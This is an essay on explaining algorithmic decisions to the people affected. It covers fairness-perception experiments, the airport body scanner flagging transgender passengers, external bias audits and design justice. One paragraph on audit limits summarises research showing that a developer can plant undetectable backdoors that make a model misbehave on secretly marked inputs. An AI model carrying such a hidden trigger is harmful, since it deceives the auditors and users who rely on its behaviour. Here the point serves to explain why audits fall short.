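Binns and colleagues compared different explanations. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, come closer to comparing explanations with justifications. They recruited 4,250 people, representative of German adults under 70 by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate who applied for a master's in psychology. Some participants read that a human had made the decisions, and others read that the decisions were fully automated.

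Participants also received different reasons. The table paraphrases the reasons for the daycare refusal. Its last two columns show how much each reason raised the fairness rating compared with giving no reason, on a seven-point scale and across all three decisions.

| Reason | What the mother reads | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.30 | +0.39 |
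| Rule | Places depend on capacity, so that children get care close to home when they need it | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Rule and counterfactual | The rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | +1.10 | +0.74 |
| Rule and cause | The rule, and that the centres she chose have no free places | +1.22 | +0.82 |

Stating the rule alone raised ratings little more than the empty reason did, and no more for human decisions. Applying the rule to the person's case raised them much more, especially for automated decisions. Without any reasons, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than human ones, but with reasons specific to the case the gap fell to about 0.2.

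The daycare rule contains part of a justification, because it mentions the purpose of providing care close to home. But none of the daycare notices gives reasons for the rule, such as why the authority puts distance ahead of a family's need. The experiment shows that people want to know how a rule applies to the case, which a refused applicant could learn from an explanation. It does not show how they would respond to a full argument for the rule.

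In the university case, when a human had made the decision, people rated the empty reason as fairer than the actual rule, and they rated reasons specific to the case no higher than the empty one. This may be because a stated rule gives people something to disagree with. If so, a university could get higher fairness ratings by withholding its rule.

### The chance to contest

An institution can also change what people are able to do about a decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, whose bank refuses a loan for a house or a holiday. They varied three things separately:

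- Kim either got no explanation or learned the weight of each factor and which changes would have led to approval.
- The system either decided alone or passed cases to a bank employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either could not contest the refusal, could object and send new information for the same process to reconsider, or could ask another person to decide afresh.

Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors. The chance to contest improved ratings of the procedure and accounted for 14 per cent of the corresponding variation. Both ratings predicted how fair people found the decision overall, but the procedure rating did so more strongly. Adding the bank employee had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, even though 75 participants asked in their written comments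 for more human involvement. They may have wanted someone Kim could talk to, as some of them said, rather than someone checking the system out of sight.

People rated the chance to contest the refusal about equally whether or not Kim got an explanation, even though it is hard to argue against unknown reasons. They may have been responding more to the existence of an appeal than to Kim's prospects of winning it.

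Participants also did not think an appeal gave Kim much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new decision by a human. The ratings may have stayed low because many people object to the bank's policy, which new information about Kim's finances would not address. When Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people in a preliminary study what they would want to contest, 28 named the factors or their weights and 10 named the use of AI.

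This favours explaining more than just the result. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) proposes that institutions also explain why they developed and deployed a system, and that researchers study explanations in relation to people's right to contest decisions. In a separate study on contesting decisions by public AI systems, Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The participants wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and they wanted responsibility to lie with the right people. An automatic letter could provide little of this, even if it explained the decision well.

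### Empty reasons and irrelevant detail

Like the German experiment, a well-known 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues tested an empty reason. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said only that she had to make copies.

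Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten were told how the app supposedly used her age, weight and height, and how certain the recommendation was.

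| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are tiny, and all the participants had a background in computing. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content, since they promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. Henning and Langenbach provide better evidence. In their much larger sample, the empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of the best reason when the decision was automated, and almost half when a human made it. When a decision matters, people seem to notice whether a reason has any content, but an empty reason still helps the institution that gives it.

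True information can seriously mislead people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

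The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates along with the model's predictions, and asked them to judge who would pass the exam. One group saw each candidate's profile and learned that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information was accurate but didn't reveal how the model worked. For the similar candidates, the researchers showed real exam results, because showing the model's predictions would have revealed how it worked.

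The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. It averaged 25.3 on a trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 people noted a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. The extra detail led people to rate the model as fairer with respect to race, but didn't significantly change ratings of gender bias or of the model's ethics overall.

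### Accepting a decision and having reason to accept it

Correll and colleagues could call this trust unjustified because they had designed the model and knew that it was discriminatory. In most of the other experiments, nobody had established whether the decision was right or the policy defensible. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) describes perceived fairness as a subjective perception of appropriateness. A high rating is evidence of how people perceived a decision, but it is evidence about the decision itself only if they had the information and opportunity to judge it well.

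People can also reject a decision that is justified. In the lab study by Binns and colleagues, almost everyone thought it very unfair for a computer to choose which passengers would lose their seats on an overbooked flight. They may have been right to blame the airline for overbooking, but someone has to stay behind once there are more passengers than seats, so even the best method of choosing might have been rated poorly. Similarly, students who call Parcoursup unfair may have a good objection or may only be disappointed with their result.

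Some researchers treat acceptance as a goal in its own right. In the theoretical paper *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) recommend that public bodies give reasons for their decisions instead of opening the whole process, because this can make the decisions seem legitimate without the harms of full transparency. They point out that a democracy can't rely on coercion, which is costly and morally objectionable, so it needs people to regard its decisions as worthy of acceptance.

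This is a good reason to care about acceptance, and a public body has a problem if nobody accepts its sound decisions. But acceptance cannot be the only test of the reasons it gives. If it were, adding accurate but irrelevant charts to a model that fails every Black man would count as an improvement.

### Fewer appeals, right or wrong

The difference matters most when an explanation affects whether people challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision that a judge had made with the help of AI. Some read about how the AI worked, some read about how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

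ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the averages on seven-point scales. With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. These changes are large, but the headline overstates them. The middle of the scale is 4, so people who got an explanation were on average close to neutral about the process and still inclined to appeal.

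The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling that the court respected them. A court shows respect by explaining its rulings, but it could explain a mistaken ruling just as respectfully, and the person who lost would then be less likely to have it corrected.

Whether fewer appeals are good news depends on which ones disappear. Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and 60 per cent of people appeal when they get no explanation. Two different explanations could each reduce the number of appeals to 500:

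| Explanation | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | All appeals | Wrong rulings nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 540 | 600 | 40 |
| Reassures everyone equally | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Helps people recognise mistakes | 95 | 405 | 500 | 5 |

A court that counted only appeals would think the two explanations equally good. The Dublin researchers compared explanations but, as far as the press release describes the study, did not compare right rulings with wrong ones, so either explanation could have produced their result. A drop in appeals is therefore not a good reason to recommend explanations to courts. Missed appeals against wrong rulings would also harm people other than those who didn't appeal, because a fault in a shared system may come to light only when somebody challenges a decision.

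Kolářová and Schmude propose a better aim for justifications, which is to help people judge whether an outcome is acceptable and choose a suitable way to contest it. By this standard, a good account of a wrong decision should make people more likely to object. Some evidence suggests that understanding can have this effect. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust when people looked at visual explanations of biased models, and lower trust is the right response to a biased model.

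Researchers could test this directly by varying both the explanation and whether the decision is right. A good explanation would widen the gap between people's acceptance of right decisions and of wrong ones. Researchers could also measure what people decide instead of how they feel. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions unassisted, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation about its fairness. The researchers assessed how fair the decisions were. That is a sensible measure for people who decide about others, but a prisoner refused parole needs an explanation for a different purpose.

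### Imagined losses

Participants in these experiments mostly rated decisions about strangers, such as Sarah and Kim. Some imagined losing in court, but none had a real loan, daycare place or court case at stake. Several of the studies recruited through online platforms that pay people to take part, and participants spent a median of under eight minutes on Kim's case.

People who are actually refused something may react differently, though it is hard to say in which direction. In the German experiment, parents rated the daycare refusal 0.15 points lower than other people did, perhaps because they could more easily imagine themselves in the mother's position. Yet people with experience of such procedures gave higher ratings. A real applicant has more reason to study an explanation closely, so irrelevant charts might impress her less, but she also has more reason to reject a good explanation.

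People's stated intentions are an especially poor guide to whether they will appeal. Saying that one would appeal takes no money or effort, unlike the real appeals over French admissions. Explanations might reduce appeals most among people who were already unsure whether they could afford to appeal, and a questionnaire about an imagined ruling would not show this.

A university could find out more by randomly sending different explanations to its real rejected applicants and recording how many appeal and how many succeed. In the court example, if every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds and all others fail, 10 per cent of appeals succeed when people get no explanation or the reassuring one, and 19 per cent succeed when they get the one that helps them recognise mistakes. The university would also need to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested, because the success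 rate also depends on whether the appeal committee can recognise a mistake.

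## Airport body scanners and what can be known about a system from outside

Most participants in these experiments judged decisions about strangers. *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock, describes a real decision that the person affected correctly predicted. In June 2017 Costanza-Chock, a design scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stood in the security queue at Detroit airport, almost certain that the body scanner would lead to a physical search, and it did. Costanza-Chock did not need to know how the scanner's software identified threats to predict this. When the news organisation ProPublica asked how it did so in 2019, neither the manufacturer nor the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, answered.

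### Flagged under either button

The scanner uses radio waves to form an image of the body beneath the clothes, and software checks the image for hidden objects. Before each scan, an officer pressed a pink button for a female passenger or a blue one for a male passenger, usually after a glance. The software compared the passenger's body with a statistical norm for the selected sex. If any part differed too much, the screen highlighted it in yellow on an outline of a body, and an officer had to search the passenger.

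Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, could predict the scanner's result for either button. Their breasts would not fit the male norm if the officer pressed the blue button, and their groin would not fit the female norm if the officer pressed the pink one. In Detroit, the screen highlighted their groin.

The protocol then required a male officer to search men and a female officer to search women. A male officer said "I'll do it!" and walked over, but a female officer stopped him and asked what Costanza-Chock preferred. Costanza-Chock would have preferred neither, but the protocol did not allow that. The female officer did the search while other travellers watched.

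Changing only one of these design choices would have achieved little. If passengers had chosen the button themselves, the software would still have compared Costanza-Chock's body with one of the same two norms. A third button would have needed a third norm. Even with a perfect model of the body, there would have been some alarms, since baggy clothes and sequins can also cause them. The protocol would still have offered only a man or a woman to do the search.

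### What passengers and officers could work out

One correct prediction is weak evidence about how the scanner works, since sequins can also set it off. But the same thing usually happened to Costanza-Chock, and other people's experiences fit the same explanation. Several cisgender women (women who are not transgender) told ProPublica that their breasts had set off the alarm after an officer scanned them as male. They thought the officer had judged by their short hair or, in one case, baggy clothes.

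When one officer was unsure of a passenger's gender, she picked a button at random and asked afterwards whether she had scanned the person correctly. If not, she sent them through again and pressed the other button. This was in effect an experiment, because the passenger's body is the same in both scans. If the alarm goes away, the choice of button was the likely cause.

Staff elsewhere had noticed the pattern too. *Aviation Security* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew on 12 discussion groups with officers at four airports. Officers in every group had seen the scanners frequently raise alarms on transgender passengers, on people in religious headwear or on people with coarse hair.

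Costanza-Chock also writes that low-paid workers labelled the data used to train the software, which nobody could learn by walking through a scanner. But Costanza-Chock's prediction of being flagged did not depend on this fact, because the result would have been the same whether engineers had written the two norms by hand or a computer had learned them from thousands of scans.

People also learn from experience mainly about their own group. A Sikh representative told Congress that turbans virtually guarantee extra screening, and a civil rights lawyer's organisation reported that officers often search Black women's natural or braided hair. Costanza-Chock, who is white, would not have learned about either problem from the Detroit scan. Costanza-Chock draws on Black feminist thought to accept that knowledge from any one standpoint is partial, and to argue that designers should redesign systems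 around the experience of the people those systems harm.

Passengers also could not tell how often the scanners flagged people like them. ProPublica found that 298 of the civil rights complaints made to TSA between January 2016 and April 2019, or 5 per cent, concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up slightly less than 1 per cent of the population. But complaints are a poor measure of how often the scanners raise alarms. Of 174 transgender and gender nonconforming people who described their experiences to ProPublica, only 14 said they had complained to TSA.

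TSA also did not know which kinds of passengers its scanners flagged, because it kept no records of this. Its officials gave limited resources, privacy and unreliable data as the reasons. Privacy is a serious concern, since few passengers would want an officer to record that they are transgender. TSA could avoid this problem by sending volunteers through the scanners and counting the alarms. Reading the software's code would not replace that count.

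### What TSA has changed

Advocacy groups wrote to TSA about its treatment of transgender travellers in December 2010. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have let the public comment before it made scanners its main screening method. TSA did not start taking comments until 2013, and it kept the buttons for another ten years.

| Design choice | In June 2017 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
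| Interface | Officer presses a male or female button | One scan button for everyone, at all upgraded machines by June 2023 |
| Body model | Software compares the body with a male or female norm | New software that does not need the passenger's sex |
| Search protocol | A male or female officer does the search | Still a male or female officer, with transgender officers barred from searches since February 2025 |

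TSA (2022) announced the new software in March 2022. In the meantime, the agency let officers rescan passengers with the other gender button after an alarm in a sensitive area. This helped a woman whom an officer had scanned as male, but it would not have helped Costanza-Chock, whose body fitted neither the male nor the female norm.

Defense Daily's *Leidos To Upgrade Airport Body Scanners With AI Technology* describes the replacement as an AI-based algorithm. It went into scanners at about 340 airports. At a sample of about 20 airports, TSA found that half as many passengers needed a pat-down as the year before, and GAO reports that the improvement lasted through fiscal year 2024. TSA planned further updates for 2026, which had reduced alarms again in testing.

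These figures show an improvement for passengers overall, but they do not show what happened to transgender passengers. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 passengers are transgender, and that the old software flagged 80 of them and 990 of the other 9,900, for a total of 1,070 alarms. New software could halve that total to 535 by flagging the same 80 transgender passengers and only 455 of the others. Transgender passengers would be flagged as often as before, but their risk of an alarm would go from eight times that of other passengers to about 17 times.

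Early tests at two airports gave some reason to check, because the new software led to more groin pat-downs. TSA said it had fixed this and that later tests found no statistically significant increase. GAO recommended that TSA assess whether its screening complies with its own rules against discrimination, and in January 2026 GAO still listed that recommendation as unfinished.

The search protocol has become more restrictive, at least for staff. After President Trump's executive order recognising only two unchangeable sexes, TSA barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs. *First Amended Complaint* (Mittereder, 2026), from a lawsuit by one of these officers, quotes a TSA document under which pat-downs depend on "both the traveler's and officer's biological sex". The rules for passengers are less strict. Officers go by appearance and accept a passenger's correction, according to internal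 documents reported in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* (2025). If a passenger says they are neither male nor female, officers must reply that someone "of the same sex" has to search them. Costanza-Chock may now set off fewer alarms, but after an alarm would face much the same problem as in Detroit.

The new software is also harder to understand from outside. Passengers knew the old system had two buttons, and a second scan with the other one could show that the first had caused the alarm. The new software has no button to change, so a passenger whose groin is flagged cannot easily tell whether the cause is their body, their clothes or chance.

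### From one person's experience to an audit

Costanza-Chock points to Joy Buolamwini, an MIT computer scientist who has measured this kind of bias. Buolamwini, who is Black, had found that face-detection software recognised her face only when she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classify a face as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had no access to the services' code or training data. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

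| Company | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Microsoft's service misclassified only 6.3 per cent of all faces in the first audit. Its error rate was 10.7 per cent for women and 12.9 per cent for darker-skinned people, so even an audit that checked sex and skin type separately would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Costanza-Chock criticises audits that look at one characteristic at a time for the same reason.

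The second audit suggests that publishing the results of the first had an effect. The three companies it had covered all improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. This was not a controlled experiment, though, and the three companies might have improved anyway. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that inferred gender. Better accuracy had not settled whether a company should guess people's gender from their faces, and the audits could not settle that either. Because they sorted everyone into male and female, they also could not show how the services treated nonbinary people.

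### A flaw that patients could not see

At an airport, the screen shows a passenger that the scanner has flagged them. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss an American healthcare algorithm that helped choose people with complex needs for a programme of extra care, but gave patients no such signal. A patient who was not invited might not know that a score existed, let alone that healthier people had higher ones.

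In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the problem in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The programme automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

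The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated their need. If the programme had put sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones, the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

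The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got a similar result. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent.

The researchers had more information than an ordinary outsider would. The hospital's data included the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later health, and the researchers knew what the algorithm was built to predict. Knowing what it was built to predict was enough to raise the suspicion, but even with the complete code, they could not have measured the harm without health records.

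### What outside tests miss

An audit can establish a disparity without finding its cause. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar and colleagues (2018) altered the skin colour in photographs and found that skin colour itself was not the main cause of the disparity reported in *Gender Shades*. Other methods pointed to differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks. Changing the photographs required no access to a model's internals, so an outsider can rule out some causes. Ruling out causes is much harder for a scanner, where the fault might lie in the sensor, the body model or the threshold for an alarm. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a system cannot study its components separately.

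Tests can also miss rare failures. If a scanner fails for one passenger in 1,000, 1,000 test scans have a 37 per cent chance of showing no failures, and it takes about 3,000 scans to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 2 million passengers a day, such a fault would affect 2,000 people daily. Rare failures are even harder to detect in small groups. When TSA compared screening times for passengers with and without disabilities, its officials said that the sample of disabled passengers was too small to support firm conclusions.

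An auditor with access to a model's weights can search for inputs that are likely to cause a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up. This matters most if someone has hidden a fault on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can make a model misbehave on secretly marked inputs, and that nobody could feasibly find even one such input by querying the model. For some kinds of model, the paper shows that even full access to the weights and training data would not reveal the fault. Access to the weights therefore helps auditors look for rare failures but does not guarantee that they will find them.

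Test results can also go out of date. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because the results are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditors test the same version that people face, under similar conditions. Costanza-Chock's reliable prediction about the two buttons stopped being useful in 2023, when the buttons were removed. Auditors who know a system's training data can guess where it will do badly next, but they still have to test it again after each update.

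What people can learn about a system from outside depends on whether they can compare their results. ProPublica interviewed Olivia, a transgender woman who said she had to expose her genitals to officers before they would let her fly. She complained, and TSA filed the complaint in a category marked "not transgender". It later refused her request for the evidence it had reviewed. Many others did not complain because they did not know how, feared revealing that they were transgender or did not want to relive the experience. Borrowers and patients are in an even worse position because most never meet the people who got a different result.

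### When someone has to look inside

Affected people can object to a system without seeing its internals. Passengers can show that scanners flag transgender people more often if someone counts the alarms. Whether a health programme should predict cost or need is a question about its aim, which the developer can state in a sentence. Casper and colleagues treat such information about how developers built and used a system as a separate kind of access from queries and weights. This information is often more useful than the weights for judging impact.

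Finding which component to repair and checking properly for hidden rules and rare failures require looking inside the system, but an independent inspector can do this for everyone. A passenger who wants the searches to stop should not have to diagnose the software first.

Knowing the scanner's internals would not settle whether the searches are justified. Some officers told GAO that the alarms were not discriminatory, because the scanner flags anything that differs from its standard, whoever the passenger is. Costanza-Chock could accept this explanation and still object to the standard. TSA does have a reason to check passengers' groins carefully, since it adopted the scanners after a man tried to blow up a plane in 2009 with explosives hidden in his underwear. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how many dangerous objects the alarms find, how many the scanners miss and whether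 a less intrusive check would work as well. A leaked report from before mid-2015 showed that officers had missed nearly all the weapons and explosives that government investigators tried to smuggle past them in a secret test. TSA may have good reason to keep current figures from the public, but it could give them to an independent body, as the CJEU requires of companies that claim a trade secret.

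## Design Justice, a proposal that affected communities should lead design

Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020), which also opens with the search in Detroit, argues that the people a design harms should lead its design and own the result. Independent inspectors could tell the public whether airport scanners find enough weapons to justify the searches, but travellers like Costanza-Chock would still have had no say in the decision to compare every passenger with a male or a female norm. The argument builds on movements of Scandinavian workers and disabled people that had already won some control over design.

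### Workers and disabled people demand a say

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s and 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into workplaces. Trade unions feared that managers would use the new systems to cut jobs and replace skilled work with unskilled work. *Design Practices* (2020), the book's second chapter, describes how unionists responded by working with software developers such as Kristen Nygaard. One Norwegian programme aimed to let workers bargain collectively over technology, as they did over pay.

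Some early attempts to design software collaboratively failed, partly because the available technology left little room for new ideas. The first well-known success was UTOPIA, in which a Nordic printworkers' union, researchers and technologists worked with newspaper typographers on a page-layout program. Much of a typographer's skill is tacit, meaning she can use it but would struggle to write it down for a programmer. Magana Arango and Shilton describe in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* how early practitioners dealt with this through cooperative prototyping, in which workers and designers built trial versions together.

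According to Costanza-Chock, participatory design in the United States often lost its concern for democracy at work, and some firms used workshops only to collect product ideas. *Participatory AI* (2025) proposes returning to the older model by making AI design a subject of collective bargaining. Unions can back their objections with a strike, while workshop participants usually have nothing to bargain with.

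Disability activists popularised the slogan "Nothing about us without us" in the 1980s and 1990s. They opposed the medical model of disability, which locates the problem in a person's body, and argued that buildings and institutions cause much of the disability. A designer who follows the medical model might look for a device that lets a wheelchair user walk, when the user may prefer a ramp and a wider bathroom door.

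Some designers try to understand wheelchair users' preferences by spending time in a wheelchair themselves. Costanza-Chock cites a meta-analysis that discredited these simulations. A designer who is new to a wheelchair lacks an experienced user's skills, so she overestimates the user's limitations and misjudges what would help.

Through protests, lawsuits and lobbying, activists also turned some of their demands into obligations, helping to secure the Americans with Disabilities Act and technical standards for accessibility. A standard influences more projects than a single workshop does, because it also applies to designers who would never have held one.

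### Ten principles from a workshop in Detroit

Costanza-Chock did not invent the term "design justice". In the summer of 2015, thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers drafted a set of shared principles at a workshop during Detroit's Allied Media Conference, an annual gathering of media makers and activists. Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore had planned the workshop because they thought good intentions were not enough to stop designers from reproducing inequality. The network that grew out of the workshop revised the principles at the 2017 conference. Costanza-Chock was flying home from that conference when the scanner flagged them.

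The Design Justice Network published the current version of its principles in 2018 and calls it a living document. In its *Design Justice Issue 3* (2017), the first principle began with dismantling exploitative structures, followed by empowering "communities". The 2018 version begins with sustaining, healing and empowering "our communities", so its writers now speak as members of the communities they design for. The ten principles fall into four groups.

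| Subject | Principles | What they ask of designers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1, 3, 9 | Strengthen communities and seek freedom from oppression; put a design's impact above the designer's intentions; avoid exploiting people or the earth |
| Expertise | 2, 5, 6 | Centre the people directly affected; treat everyone's experience as expertise; act as a facilitator |
| Process | 4, 7, 10 | Work in an accountable, accessible and collaborative way; share knowledge and tools; look first for what already works locally |
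| Result | 8 | Work towards sustainable outcomes that the community leads and controls |

The sixth principle is that everyone is an expert based on their own experience. This is plausible if it means that people have authority over what they know, but not if it lets one person overrule another about everything. For example, a borrower may know that she defaulted because she was ill, but not how often people who default during an illness default again. A statistician may know how often they do without having thought to ask why she defaulted.

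### How two tests can both miss a harm

Experience matters especially when the usual categories miss the people who are harmed. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for the way race, sex and other categories combine, so that Black women can face discrimination that neither white women nor Black men face.

One of Crenshaw's examples is a case that Black women brought against General Motors. According to *Design Justice*, the court held that the company did not systematically discriminate against women, because it hired white women. The court also found too little evidence of discrimination against Black people, because the company hired many Black men for the production line. The court did not allow the women to claim discrimination specifically as Black women.

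A hypothetical employer with 1,000 applicants shows how the same thing can happen in a statistical test.

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 440 | 220 | 50% |
| White women | 360 | 180 | 50% |
| Black men | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Black women | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The employer hires 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, and 50 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants. Tested separately, neither gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Yet a Black woman has less than half of anyone else's chance of getting a job, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap.

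Testing every combination helps only if the groups are large enough. If five Black women had applied and the employer had hired one, the rate would still be 20 per cent but would prove little. Crenshaw found that some courts let Black women use figures only about Black women, which left them with numbers too small to prove much. Other courts required figures about all women, which hid the disparity. The problem of small numbers is a good reason to listen to people's accounts as well as count outcomes, since a handful of applicants may be able to describe a pattern they could never prove statistically.

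The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins coined the term "matrix of domination" for the larger structure in which race, class and gender work as interlocking systems of oppression. Intersectionality concerns what happens to people where these systems meet, and the matrix describes how they together distribute advantages and penalties. Collins holds that everyone receives some of each. At the airport, for example, Costanza-Chock faced a search because of their gender but expected their white skin, US citizenship and position at MIT to protect them from worse treatment.

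Collins also distinguishes three levels at which people experience and resist oppression: their own lives, their communities and social institutions. Costanza-Chock applies these levels to AI. A form with only two genders affects a person's own life, and rules for moderating posts affect which communities can flourish online. The institutional level includes the laws, executive orders and decision software that together determine who can immigrate to the United States. An auditor could test such software for bias without asking why the government wants it.

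The matrix is more useful for finding harms than for weighing them. It would lead a bank to ask how its policy affects disabled women on low incomes, but it does not determine how much credit the bank should extend to them if that means charging other borrowers more.

### Who designs, who benefits and who can refuse

Costanza-Chock defines design justice as both a way of analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens and a community trying to distribute them more fairly. For a particular system, this means asking who designs it, who benefits, who is harmed, who owns the result and whether anyone should build it.

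Hiring a more diverse group of designers answers only part of the first question. *Design Practices* cites figures showing that women held 26 per cent of US technology jobs and Black women held 3 per cent of programming jobs. But research suggests that even diverse teams tend to imagine users from the dominant social group unless someone specifies otherwise. A team that mirrored the population would still work for a company with reasons to serve its most profitable customers first.

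The benefits of design include credit and ownership as well as a working product. Costanza-Chock prefers the account of Twitter's origin told by developers who took part, in which activists had already built a messaging tool, TXTMob, to help protesters keep ahead of the police at the 2004 Republican convention. In the usual story, the idea came from one of Twitter's founders. Participants in design workshops similarly provide ideas, while the professional designers and their employers usually keep the patents, profits and fame. Under design justice, communities would own both the design process and what it produces.

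The last question can make the others unnecessary. One researcher interviewed for a study that Costanza-Chock co-wrote described an iPad tool meant to let elderly people assess themselves. It failed completely, and a brochure did much better. Another interviewee had worked on a text-message system for registering voters, to which the team added a voting function because it could, without considering that phone companies might be able to reveal how people had voted.

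Refusing to build a system does not necessarily stop the policy it was meant to carry out. In one US case, protests delayed automation without changing the policy. The Department of Homeland Security wanted software to predict from social media which immigrants would be "good" or "bad". After the protests, it said in 2018 that this was beyond present-day capabilities, and planned to pay 180 people to monitor profiles by hand instead. By 2025, as Pamuk describes, the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' posts.

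### What this adds to consultation and bias testing

In a consultation, an institution asks people about a project it has already defined. The institution can act on their answers without fixing the main problem. In 2016 the dating app Tinder responded to complaints by letting users display genders other than "man" and "woman", but it still used those two categories to search for and match people. Users might have chosen differently if they could have redesigned the matching as well as the label.

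Bias testing has a similar limit, because an auditor usually takes the system's purpose as given. An audit might show that a bank's model makes mistakes equally often for every group without addressing whether the bank should treat a default during an illness like any other default. Costanza-Chock wants designers to begin by asking community organisers what they are already working on and whether design could help. The organisers might ask for an emergency loan fund instead of a better credit model.

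Design justice affects how a bank can justify its decisions. If borrowers help set a model's purpose, the bank has to answer their objections before it trains the model. It can then tell a refused applicant which objections people in her position raised and what it did about them.

She would not yet have enough reason to accept the rule. The borrowers who helped write it could have made a mistake, and she never authorised them to agree to it for her. Participation can improve the reasons for a decision and show that the institution heard the other side, but the decision still needs good reasons.

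Costanza-Chock also claims that affected people produce ideas that outsiders would be very unlikely to have. The claim is plausible, and UTOPIA and the failure of disability simulations lend it some support, but there is less direct evidence. Designers often work with personas, short profiles of imagined users, and Costanza-Chock found no study comparing designers' invented personas with actually including diverse users. In the study Costanza-Chock co-wrote, nearly all of the 109 interviewees said the people most affected had to be involved throughout. But the interviewees worked on technology for social justice, so many probably believed this already.

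### How much power participants usually get
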